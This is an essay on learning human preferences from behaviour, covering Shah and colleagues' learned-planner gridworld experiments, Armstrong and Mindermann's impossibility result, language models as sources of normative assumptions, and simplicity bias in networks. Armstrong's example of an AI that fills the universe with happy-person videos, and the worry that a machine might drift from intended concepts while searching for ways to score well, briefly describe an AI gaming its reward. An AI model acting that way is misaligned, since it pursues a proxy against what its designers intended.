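All their methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on every map. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different habits for different kinds of task. Rohin Shah, the first author, told Filan (2020) in a podcast interview that he could not state the assumption formally, because a single planner can contain a separate rule for every map. In practice, he used one network for all the maps and relied on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions, which he compared to a simplicity prior over planners.

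The assumption does not rule out the negated split, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the demonstrator plans perfectly to minimize it. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two further assumptions.

One assumption is that somebody knows the true rewards for some of the maps. The program trains the planner on those maps, freezes it, and then trains the rewards for the rest.

The other assumption is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Before using any of the demonstrator's behaviour, the program generates random maps and rewards, computes perfect routes for them, and trains the network to imitate those routes. The network is then a nearly optimal planner, and the program uses it to infer initial rewards for the demonstrator's maps before training the planner and the rewards jointly.

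Without the optimal start, the method relies only on joint training and the assumption of a single planner. This version is close to a test of Occam's razor that uses the network's own inductive bias instead of description length.

### Results for twelve simulated people

Each map was a random 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had non-zero rewards. For each demonstrator, the program received behaviour from 8,000 maps. In the version with known rewards, it also received the rewards for 7,000 of these maps and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Shah and colleagues repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

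Six of the twelve demonstrators made no random errors. One was optimal, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive about temptation and one sophisticated, like Alice and Beth in the work of Evans and colleagues. A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these, more likely to choose moves that looked better.

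The program scored an inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much true reward the resulting route collected, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on identifying the best square on the map. A separate test measured how often the learned planner and rewards predicted the demonstrator's moves when the walls were rearranged but the rewards were unchanged.

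| Method | True reward, average of 12 demonstrators | True reward, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Joint training from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Network fixed as an optimal planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
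| Network fixed as a noisily rational planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Exact value iteration in place of the network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Both methods with an added assumption did better on average than fixing the planner in advance. For the six demonstrators without noise, joint training that started from an optimal planner averaged about 87%, as did assuming an optimal planner throughout. For the six noisy demonstrators, joint training averaged 86%, compared with 85% for assuming noisy rationality. The overall improvement therefore came from adapting to whether a demonstrator was noisy, which neither fixed planner could do. There is little sign that joint training corrected systematic errors.

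The order of the steps may explain this. The program first infers rewards as if the demonstrator were optimal, so a detour caused by an error can affect the inferred rewards before the planner can account for it. The task also gave the method little to correct. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality works on these maps whenever the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, despite any mistakes on the way.

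Known rewards made a clearer difference for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The inferred rewards earned 98.5% for the naive discounter and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% when assuming noisy rationality. This is the best evidence in the paper that a network can learn a systematic error and allow for it. But for the noiseless overconfident demonstrator, the same method earned 82.1%, less than the 87.5% from assuming the demonstrator was optimal.

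Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner was much larger than the benefit of learning one. They replaced the network with a smoothed but exact form of value iteration, which raised the score for the optimal demonstrator to 98.1%. Shah told Filan that his network, which ran only ten rounds, probably could not have represented optimal planning exactly. The conclusion holds for the noiseless demonstrators, for whom the exact planner averaged 96%, but not for the noisy ones, for whom it averaged 48%, well below either learning method.

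The paper seems to label one result inconsistently. For the optimal demonstrator, its text gives a score of 86.2% for joint training from an optimal start, but its full results table gives 88.5% for that method and lists 86.2% for a variant that alternates between training the planner and the rewards. The difference does not affect any of the comparisons here.

### Better predictions with worthless rewards

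Joint training without the optimal start predicted behaviour best for all twelve demonstrators, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner made the worst predictions but inferred the best rewards for the optimal demonstrator. Predictive accuracy would therefore have been a bad way to choose among these methods for inferring rewards.

The training error measures only how well the planner and the rewards together reproduce the demonstrator's moves, so a high number on a square need not mean that the demonstrator wants to go there. The planner could instead learn to move toward low numbers, as in the negated split, or the planner and the rewards could share a more arbitrary code. Each map has 196 adjustable rewards, training doesn't penalize large ones, and a planner trained from scratch can learn to use them in whatever way improves its predictions.

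Starting with an optimal planner gives the numbers a meaning before joint training begins, because the planner already moves toward places with high numbers. It probably also reduces accuracy somewhat, by keeping the planner close to its starting point when a more unusual planner would fit better.

Without the start, joint training scored 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, with a margin of error of 3.7 points each time. Alternating training without the start was just as useless, but its scores varied from −0.8% to −8.7%. The score depends on the maps, the true rewards and the inferred rewards, so identical scores suggest that the inferred rewards led to the same routes whoever the demonstrator was. This would happen if the planner ignored the rewards. Changing the rewards would then not improve the predictions, so gradient descent would leave them at their starting values. The network would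 have found the indifferent split, which Armstrong and Mindermann had built by hand.

That explanation is an inference, and the prediction test counts against it. A planner that ignored the rewards would have only the wall positions to work from, so it is hard to see how it could predict a walker's destination better than planners that used the rewards. Perhaps the rewards changed enough to guide the learned planner but too little to change which square was best for a perfect planner. The table may also contain an error. Inspecting the inferred rewards would settle this, but the paper reports only their scores. In each case, good prediction did not produce usable rewards.

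### What an optimal start assumes about people

Starting from an optimal planner builds in the normative assumption that people mostly do what gets them what they want, which behaviour cannot confirm. This assumption is looser than noisy rationality because joint training can still add systematic errors to the planner. But it is still a claim about people that the designers made, rather than one the network learned.

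How strongly the assumption affects the result is partly accidental. Filan pointed out that the influence of a starting point depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are. A designer could instead add an explicit penalty for moving away from the optimal planner, and set its size deliberately. Shah replied that initialisation was just the first approach he had thought of, and agreed that a penalty seemed better.

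The assumption is also least useful where people's errors are largest. Joint training from an optimal start produced its two lowest scores, 75.8% and 77.0%, with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, the same demonstrators for whom known rewards worked best. Anyone who assumes that people plan optimally will mistake a frequent lapse for a preference, as will anyone who assumes noisy rationality.

Known rewards avoid that problem, but someone must first establish what they are. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so, in the standard theory of rational choice, are worth exactly twice as much as one. Many people's choices in the Allais paradox violate that theory. An experimenter who uses it to set the "known" rewards has already assumed that a special preference for certainty is an error.

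The experiment covers only a small part of the general question. It used a small convolutional network and simulated demonstrators, each of which kept the same errors on all 8,000 maps. The network learned only from their moves, without any text in which people explain, regret or excuse what they did. Shah expected that an assistant asked to design a city would learn what people want mainly by reading, surveying them and checking its plans with them. He estimated that watching people would contribute much less than a fifth of what it learned.

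### Later attempts

The closest successor leaves the planner out. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, collect examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards behind it, and train a network to go directly from behaviour to reward. One part, f, condenses a set of observed behaviours τ into a summary. Another part, g, uses the summary to predict the reward of any situation s. Training minimises the average of

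( g(s, f(τ)) − R(s) )²

over many tasks. The behaviour does not have to be a sensible attempt at anything. A gesture will do, as long as the data show what people who make that gesture usually want.

Schwarzer and colleagues report near-perfect scores on Shah and colleagues' gridworld benchmark and good results on simulated robot tasks. They also prove that, with enough data and under standard technical assumptions, the method's inferences become as good as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, so the guarantee would not cover a network trained on people who rarely give in to temptation and then used on people who often do.

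The researchers describe their network as having no built-in bias about how agents plan, so its success cannot come from an architecture designed around planning. The labels are the more likely reason, because whoever recorded the students' goals had already separated values from errors. For example, if the data include many late papers by students whose recorded goal was to submit on time, the network can learn that late nights often accompany that goal.

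Other researchers have kept an explicit planner and learned less of it from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) estimates only the rationality parameter β, a single number that cannot represent a systematic error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds a model of attention from cognitive science and estimates a person's biases within it, so the researchers still choose the form of the error.

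It is unclear how accurate such models have to be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that small mistakes in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, ruin the inferred rewards. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary, an arbitrarily small mistake in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large one in the rewards when actions vary continuously. This is a concern for any learned planner, since training always leaves some error.

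An observer might learn more by intervening than by watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, while an observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. Suppose the options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. They will perceive success rates of 90% and 70%, and will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if those were the true rates. The paper proves that no method that uses only the choices can distinguish the biased person from the unbiased one better than guessing, however many choices are observed.

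Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, in which a person who already trusts an option tends to see its failures as successes. The observer can make the trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. They prove that the observer can tell the two apart with as little error as desired by making the run of failures long enough. The same test can fail for a bias that does not depend on the person's beliefs, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias by watching alone remains an open question.

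The 2018 theorem still applies when experimenters intervene, because a complete policy already includes what the person would do after any run of forced failures. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of people, both of whom want to succeed. Without that restriction, the test could not rule out that someone who keeps choosing a failing option likes that option.

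## Whether the intended split is simple for a learner that understands people

Shah and colleagues trained their network on simulated walkers without first giving it any knowledge of people, and the rewards it inferred were useless without an added assumption. A learner that already understands people might do better, because the intended split might be easy for it to describe. That would bear on Armstrong and Mindermann's unproved conjecture that the intended split is much longer than the shortest split that fits the behavior.

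### A hypothesis that the proofs allow

What critics of the 2018 paper call the Occam sufficiency hypothesis is that the intended split is itself the shortest way to generate the person's policy. This is the boldest way to reject the conjecture. The 2018 proofs allow this case, which is b = 0 in the dieter's odds. If the hypothesis is true, each degenerate split is the intended one plus a wrapper, so a search that tries programs from shortest to longest would find the intended split first.

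A larger version of the dieter's case shows why this might be true. Suppose the policy covers every choice between two of 100 foods, both at the bakery window and a day ahead. There are 4,950 pairs of foods, so a program that lists every choice needs 9,900 bits. If the dieter has stable tastes and one weakness, a much shorter program will do. It gives each food a score from 0 to 127, which takes 7 bits, uses one more bit to mark whether the food is tempting, and adds a fixed bonus to tempting foods in view. That comes to 800 bits, plus a short rule for comparing scores. This program contains something like tastes and temptation because they give the shortest summary of the choices, not because anyone specified them in advance.

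The program doesn't specify which part is the value, though. If the bonus belongs to the planner, the dieter wants salad and gives in to cake. If it belongs to the reward function, the dieter wants cake when it is in view and salad when it isn't, and never makes a mistake. Moving the bonus between the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length. So even if the shortest program for the policy has the same working parts as the intended split, a wrong split can have them too. The large odds favoring the intended split over the greedy split when b was 0 don't apply here, because this wrong split needs no wrapper around the policy.

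The critics themselves suspect that the shortest program for a real person's behaviour won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. They think it will probably have many components, and that people will have to argue about which ones a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on. One participant in the debate said he would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise.

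The shortest program might not resemble a mind. It could simulate a simple universe until its inhabitants wrote out the dieter's policy in huge letters, then read the policy off. The critics concede that a pure simplicity prior might favour such a program, but think a prior that also counts running time is better for describing a finite brain. Armstrong replies that counting running time does not remove the indifferent split, which is correct but matters only if the intended split is longer.

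### The comparison with physics

The critics' other main argument is that the case against Occam's razor proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L its laws and E everything that ever happens, so that L(C) = E. This split also has degenerate versions, such as one where C is an empty void and L is "then E happens", or one where C is the whole of E and L does nothing. Both are nearly as short as the shortest way to generate E.

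The arguments for the conjecture also apply to physics, where most people nevertheless trust Occam's razor. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information that a list of events does not, and physicists have looked for them for centuries without finishing.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies with a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The paper points out that no observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, and that the choice makes no practical difference because both theories give the same predictions. Two accounts of what a person wants can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but a machine that acts on the wrong one may do great harm.

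A commenter on the post imagines a machine watching someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. The machine might infer that the person would rather not need coffee and drinks it because of some limitation. It might equally infer that the person would want heroin after trying it, and that abstaining is a mistake. Either inference fits the behaviour if the machine pairs it with a suitable account of human irrationality. Another commenter points out that the angels would matter to someone who cared about their welfare, because that person would act differently if they believed the theory.

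The critics answer that physicists want to know both what will happen and what would have happened if, say, someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. A list of actual events doesn't settle the second question. But a policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann define it, already covers every situation the person could face. Armstrong imagines physicists with unlimited intelligence and data, who could finish their work. An observer with the same advantages and a person's complete policy would still have to decide which of the person's acts were mistakes.

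The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an *intentional stance*, in which an observer treats something as having beliefs and desires because that helps to predict it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with a stance that an observer takes to find out what someone wants and help them get it.

The difference between physics and preferences weakens the critics' appeal to physics. Occam's razor is trusted in physics because the theories it picked went on to predict well, but it would have the same record if it had picked degenerate theories that predict equally well. Its success there is therefore little evidence that it picks the right split among several that make the same predictions. The difference doesn't refute the sufficiency hypothesis, though, because it doesn't show that the intended split is long.

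### Whether facts about errors cost extra bits

Armstrong's most direct argument for the conjecture compares the two splits to computer files, each compressed as far as possible. One file unpacks to a picture. The other unpacks to the same picture and a second, very detailed one. Unless the second picture can be worked out from the first, the second file must be larger. The first picture stands for the policy and the second for the *bias function*, which gives the size of the person's mistake in every situation. The intended split supplies both, so, up to small corrections:

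K(p,R) ≥ K(π,B) ≈ K(π) + K(B|π)

Here B is the bias function, and K(B|π) is the length of the shortest program that computes B from the shortest program for the policy. K(B|π) corresponds to b in the dieter's odds.

The critics object that the argument assumes its conclusion. If the intended split is the shortest way to generate the policy, then the policy's shortest program contains everything needed to compute the bias function, and K(B|π) is close to zero. They add that a description can carry extra information without being longer, as "twenty nines" is shorter than the number it stands for but also shows how to spell "nines". Armstrong agreed that a simple route from the policy to the bias function might exist, but said that anyone who believes in one needs to support the claim, and that the failure to find one so far counts against it.

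For the dieter, the short rule "whatever they choose a day ahead is what they want" is enough to derive a complete list of mistakes from the policy. But "whatever they choose at the window is what they want" is just as short and produces the opposite list. So K(B|π) can be small without simplicity favoring the right bias function. The argument from compressed files is stronger when there are many unrelated errors. If a person had 100 biases and each needed its own 50-bit rule, the total would be 5,000 bits, far more than the few dozen that separate the degenerate splits from the shortest one. Neither side tried to answer the psychological question of whether human errors are like that or follow from a few general facts about attention, memory and time.

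Armstrong also appealed to the negated split, which is about as long as the intended one. The critics replied that anyone can add a double negation to any theory, and that Occam's razor rules out the result because it is longer. Whether it is longer depends on the description language, as the dieter's odds showed. But the negated split poses little difficulty if we assume that people usually act to get more of what they want.

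Armstrong accepts this. He told the critics that he wasn't much worried about the degenerate splits, because two bits of information would exclude them all. He worried more that other splits, almost as bad, would fit the new information too, and that the designer would have to keep adding information to exclude those until they had in effect written out the intended split by hand. One example is the split that treats temptation as a taste. It is neither empty nor perverse, and it respects the assumption that people pursue what they want, but a system that adopted it would still give the dieter cake.

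### The concession about theory of mind

The critics mention a case where people do seem to use simplicity to judge motives. Someone talks a great deal about helping the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously to charities that achieve nothing. This person may want to help but have several unrelated failings, or they may want other people, and themselves, to believe that they want to help. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason.

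Both explanations, however, came from someone who already knew what human motives are like. Nobody considers whether the donor wants nothing at all, or wants exactly the pattern of gifts they made, because the observer's theory of mind rules out those possibilities before the observer compares explanations for simplicity.

Armstrong agrees that this makes a great difference. He thinks the split between a person's preferences and their rationality is simple given human theory of mind and complex without it. People can't switch off their theory of mind, so the split always feels simple to them. This does not refute the conjecture, because a description length measured from scratch has to include the theory of mind. Studying more people does not offset that added length, because the wrapper that makes one person's split degenerate works for everyone. Armstrong (2020) notes in *Learning human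 preferences* that the impossibility result still applies when the data include the policies of every human being.

But a learner may need a theory of mind anyway, just to predict people. The policy of the student's friend includes what the friend would say if asked why the paper was late. A program that predicts the friend's answer correctly, for this student and thousands of others, needs something that functions like the friend's theory of mind. If so, a good predictor of people already contains most of what the intended split requires, and the remaining complexity lies in locating and using it.

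Armstrong describes two possibilities for how hard it is to extract the human theory of mind from a model of the human brain. In the optimistic one, a program can extract a reasonable copy given a few examples and a pointer to the Wikipedia article on theory of mind. In the pessimistic one, the theory of mind is so entangled with the rest of the brain that a program can find it only if it already has one. Armstrong was firmer in a short public talk, where he said that nobody can deduce the human theory of mind merely by observing humans, because that would solve the problem of inferring preferences, and his theorem rules out such a solution.

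This is too strong if "deduce" includes building a working copy. Consistent with the theorem, a network trained only to predict what people write can learn to predict their explanations of one another. But the theorem rules out learning from behaviour alone that these explanations are the part of the model to act on.

*Large language models can provide normative assumptions* takes this step explicitly, with the early language model GPT-3 as its example. It argues that such models encode a good deal of human theory of mind, including the normative assumptions that go with it. They can infer what someone was trying to achieve from a description of what that person did, which is what the impossibility result leaves missing. The post claimed only that GPT-3 had some judgement of this kind, and predicted that later models would have more.

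For a learner that already understands people, the relevant length is the length of the instruction that gets its existing model to produce the split, rather than the length of a program written from scratch. Stored as ordinary text, the question "What did the student want?" takes 208 bits, and "What did the student do?" takes 192. A helper that acts on the answer to the first question is trying to use the intended split, while one that treats the answer to the second as the student's goal is using the greedy split. The theory of mind might take millions of bits to write out, but the learner already has it, so its length no longer affects the comparison.

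The example is artificial, but it shows that pretraining can make the intended split simple without making it the simplest option. A simplicity prior over these two questions would still give the wrong one 2¹⁶ (65,536) times the probability of the right one. The network gets the knowledge it needs to answer from the training text, but the right question is used because a designer chooses to ask it. A good answer is therefore not yet evidence that the network's inductive bias favours the intended split.

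### What people say about their own mistakes

One commenter on the critics' argument thought that the comments people constantly make about their own behaviour let Occam's razor pick out the intended split, at least in familiar situations. People say that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational, and they deny wanting nothing at all. An account of people should fit what they say as well as what they do, and the degenerate splits seem to contradict what they say. The commenter thought that the degenerate explanation might be the simplest for a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but that an observer of humans, or of aliens from our own universe, could also use what is known about how they evolved.

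Armstrong answers that speech is also behaviour. The student's apology for the late paper is part of the student's policy, and the indifferent split accounts for it exactly as it accounts for the late nights. The greedy split also fits, because it treats the apology as something the student wanted to say. Armstrong compares this to listening to a dishonest politician. The speech reveals a lot about how the politician behaves in front of an audience, but nobody should take its content literally.

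He also gives an example in which the speaker is sincere. According to a saying attributed to Herodotus, civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Someone trying to learn human preferences from this would have to ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had seen of war, and how much he was exaggerating for effect. They would answer these questions using their own understanding of what people want and how they talk about it. The text is therefore most useful to a reader who already has the kind of knowledge it is meant to provide.

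The reply is logically sound. What people say about themselves is evidence against a degenerate split only for a learner that already gives such statements some weight. But the assumption the learner needs can be quite weak, perhaps no more than "people often mean what they say about their wants and regrets". Similarly, in Armstrong's own optimistic scenario, a small set of labelled examples, such as "the anchoring bias, as illustrated here, is a bias", would let the learner interpret the much larger body of psychology papers, encyclopedia articles and fiction. In his talk, Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest and the other 98% easy.

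Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's 2020 post, suggested a way to reduce the number of labels. People's actions and the things they approve of both give information about the same preferences, but each source has its own biases. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in the plans they endorse. A program could compare the two sources and treat whatever differs between them as bias.

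The dieter shows how far this gets. Let v be how much more the dieter values cake than salad, a the bias in what the dieter does at the window, and s the bias in what the dieter says. Suppose that choices at the window favour cake by one point and the dieter's statements favour salad by one point:

v + a = 1

v + s = −1

Subtracting gives a − s = 2, so at least one source is biased, which neither source could show alone. But the equations don't determine which one. If the statements are accurate, then s = 0, v = −1 and a = 2, which is the intended split. If the choices are accurate, then a = 0, v = 1 and s = −2, and the dieter wants cake but praises salad to look disciplined. The second reading is absurd for some dieters and correct for others, as it may be for the conspicuous donor. Martin expected that a program would still need labels about what counts as a bias, though perhaps far fewer,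 and called the size of the reduction an empirical question.

Language models learn from text in which people often distinguish hypocrisy from sincere regret. Novels contain both, and a model has to track the difference to predict them well. This weakens the worry that a program would process confessions and boasts only as strings of words. But a model that can recognize sincere regret won't necessarily rely on it when choosing how to act.

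### Values as concepts that people learn from language

A more ambitious argument holds that learning from text is close to how people get their values. The argument draws on neuroscience, though its proponents call it speculative. On this account, human values are mostly concepts that people absorb from their culture, as parents teach them, neighbours argue about them, and everyone uses them to judge others. A child who learns to predict all this talk forms fairly clear ideas of honesty or fairness. These ideas only later become attached to feelings of reward and begin to guide behaviour.

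If that is right, a network trained to predict a similar body of language should form similar concepts, whatever its design. Some researchers describe values as *natural abstractions*, which are summaries so useful for explaining the world that very different learners would arrive at them. "Tree" is a plausible example, and "what she was trying to do" could be another, since it sums up many facts about a person's behaviour in a few words.

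Proponents of this account think that learning the relevant concepts is the easiest part of the problem, and they expect larger models to do it better. They are much less sure that further training can make a machine choose according to the right concepts, or that it would keep doing so when it searches hard for ways to score well.

The proposal also leaves a difficulty about which part of a person a machine should believe. Its proponents hold that people act partly from habits shaped by reward and partly from ideas absorbed through language, and that the two often conflict. When someone gives in to temptation, for example, the habit wins. A machine that adopts the linguistic concepts sides with what people profess, which the proponents welcome because they want it to do as people say and not as they do. That may well be the right choice, but it is a normative assumption, and it would misread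 anyone whose professed values come from pressure or pretence. The proponents' own theory gives a reason for caution, since they explain propaganda as repeating one idea alongside another that people already approve of, until the approval spreads.

Armstrong's later views are closer to this side than the 2018 paper might suggest. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he asked Filan to imagine an AI trained on videos of people, with higher rewards for videos of happy people than for videos of sad ones. The best-fitting hypothesis is that the goal is the videos themselves, and a machine that believed it might fill the universe with them. The intended hypothesis is that the goal is the happiness of real people. Armstrong thinks a learner with a good model of the world would rank the intended hypothesis below the first one, but far above hypotheses that connect the rewards to stock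 prices or the moons of Jupiter, so if a designer could exclude the first, the next candidate would be close to the right one. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

This is considerably more hopeful than Armstrong's answer to the critics, in which ruling out each bad split left another. The two positions are compatible if a good model of the world rules out many of the bad splits. How many remain is an empirical matter, and Armstrong told Filan that how hard it is to extend human values to new situations was more a question for experiment than for theory.

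### Reasons to doubt that the concepts will hold

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* argues instead that people understand each other so well because their shared evolutionary history leads them to make nearly the same normative assumptions about each other. It gives the example of programmers who train a network to recognise clickbait. They choose the first examples, label the doubtful cases and decide when the results look right. Each time, they judge whether people are clicking on something they wouldn't ultimately want to see, which is a judgement about preferences and errors. They also add their own assumptions when they correct an "obvious" mistake, even if they think they are fixing a bug.

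This works because the programmers resemble the users. According to the post, it may not keep working in unfamiliar situations, because evolution produced human preferences through a series of makeshift fixes, and they lack the fairly objective definition that a category such as "dog" has. A network could learn the shared assumptions from labelled examples or from text and still extend them in ways that no person would.

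Armstrong described a more specific version of this worry in 2020, a pessimistic scenario in which errors don't form a natural group. Formally, the anchoring bias looks a lot like a taste, while racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control don't look much like anchoring or like one another. Parts of the brain also serve several purposes. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse some of the machinery of disgust. If some errors are more like preferences than like other errors, a program that learns the two categories from examples will do well near those examples and make large mistakes elsewhere. Making the program more intelligent wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on wrong labels.

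If "error" is a natural abstraction, networks with different designs and different training text should draw its boundary in about the same place, even for biases that their training text never discusses. If it is a patchwork, they should agree on well-known cases such as missed deadlines but disagree on new ones. Both views predict success on familiar examples, so that success doesn't help decide between them.

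Accurate prediction also may not lead to human-like explanations. Allowing for laziness, bias and ignorance makes a model of people more realistic, but it also gives the model more ways to explain the same act. One writer had hoped that the right kind of model would learn human values as a by-product of prediction. He gave up the idea because he came to think that any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people without using human-like explanations. He concluded that designers may have to train for such explanations directly, and noted that the standard for this training would also have to be learned from somewhere.

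Training on text partly meets this objection, because the model also has to predict people's explanations. A flexible model can predict the student's working hours without using the student's goals, but to predict what the student's friends write about those hours, it has to predict what they say about goals. The objection remains strong for the model's other predictions. A network might use one set of internal steps to produce sensible explanations and another to predict what people will do next. The gap between the two kinds of question on the SimpleToM test suggests that some networks do this.

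### From explanations to descriptions

By 2025 at least one writer on alignment considered the problem of getting human value judgements into a machine basically solved, because language models represent those judgements well and can act on them. Others disagreed. Much of the disagreement comes from treating several achievements as one. Language models make the theory-of-mind part of the problem look far easier than it did in 2018, when a designer would have had to write out a theory of mind or extract one from behaviour. This makes the conjecture less important in practice but doesn't weaken the conjecture itself, which concerns programs written from scratch.

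A model can also reproduce people's explanations of each other when those explanations are wrong. The intended split has to fit *considered* judgements, and most writing about other people, which includes gossip, flattery and blame, is not very considered. A model that predicts all of it can give either a hasty or a charitable verdict on the conspicuous donor, depending on whose voice the prompt suggests. Someone still has to specify whose judgement counts, after how much thought and with what information.

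*Large language models can provide normative assumptions* acknowledges that its method works only on text. This matters because people who describe behaviour have usually done some of the interpreting already. For example, "The student got carried away and lost track of the deadline" already separates the student's goal from the error, so a model that identifies the mistake may only be repeating the description. If the description were instead "The student worked from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. on nine nights and submitted two days late", the model would have to supply the normative assumption itself to identify the mistake.

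## What simplicity bias in trained networks can and cannot select

The debate over the 2018 conjecture was about the length of programs. Gradient descent doesn't search through programs from shortest to longest, so results about program length may not apply to a trained network. But networks have their own simplicity bias, and most measurements of it concern *functions*. A function here is a complete table of which output goes with which input.

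### Counting the functions of a small network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tried to separate the effects of a network's design, its training algorithm and the structure of its data. They chose a small problem in which each function maps seven bits to one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They gave a ten-layer network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times.

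The probability P(f) of getting a function f in this way, before any training, falls steeply with the function's complexity K(f). Ignoring a constant factor,

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

Here K(f) is an estimate based on how well a standard compression method shrinks the function's string. The symbol ≲ marks a rough upper limit, so complicated functions have to be rare, but a simple function doesn't have to be common. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) also points out that random networks are unlikely to produce some simple functions.

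The number a sets the strength of the bias. Mingard and colleagues varied it in a network with tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, by changing σ, the spread of the random weights. When σ is small, the network is in an *ordered* regime, where similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. When σ is large, it is in a *chaotic* regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) gives a = 1 for the ordered regime and a < 1 for the chaotic one.

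Slightly lowering a has a large effect because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. If a = 1, this growth cancels the fall in probability, and a random network is about as likely to compute a complicated function as a simple one. If a were 0.8, the total probability at complexity K would grow like 2^(0.2K), making complexity 100 about 1,000 times as likely as complexity 50. In the network with σ = 8, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complicated functions that together they were far more likely.

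Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the test half. When the target function was simple, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with σ = 8. When the target was very complicated, both did badly. Over 1,000 random starts, the function that the σ = 1 network found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network usually found a more complicated one.

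The same pattern appeared in larger networks on two standard collections of small images, where networks further into the chaotic regime were worse at classifying new images. Because the experiment weakens the simplicity bias while keeping the rest of the design fixed, it provides better evidence than earlier work did that the bias helps networks generalise. But it covers only plain networks on classification tasks, and Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

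A bias towards simple functions also helps only when the true function is simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that this bias improves predictions for structured data and probably worsens them for data closer to random.

### Simplicity in language models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for a similar bias in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the shortest formula for it. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences as their complexity increased, and its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned more probability to simple sequences than much smaller versions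 did.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, which is full of patterns. So Goldblum and colleagues also generated strings of ten binary symbols from GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights and no training. Strings that repeat a short pattern came up exponentially more often than irregular ones. Pretraining on text made the preference stronger. At least for such strings, both the design and the data contribute to a language model's bias.

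*Neural Redshift* (2024) suggests that transformers inherit their bias from the same building blocks that produce it in simpler networks. Some theory supports a general effect of this kind. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) proves that, for one kind of layered machine, adding layers moves the distribution of outputs towards one that favours short programs. With still more layers, the outputs become the constants "true" and "false".

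A function with a short program isn't always simple for a transformer, however. PARITY, which computes whether the number of ones in a string is even, takes one line of code. But flipping any bit changes the answer, which makes PARITY as *sensitive* as a function can be. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers with random weights lean towards low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs do, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time.

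Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) explain part of this in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They count the input strings for which flipping a single bit never changes the answer. PARITY has no such strings, while MAJORITY, which reports whether ones outnumber zeros, has a great many, because a single flip matters only when the count is nearly even. They prove that once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many such strings. It therefore almost surely does not compute PARITY or FIRST, which reports only the first bit. In their experiments the bias persisted after training, although transformers learned MAJORITY reliably.

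According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer can fit a sensitive function on long inputs only with weights so finely tuned that small changes ruin the fit. The paper also states that this alone implies nothing about how well transformers generalise in the real world. The theorems concern strings of bits whose length grows without limit, whereas an ordinary paragraph is made of words and has a fixed length.

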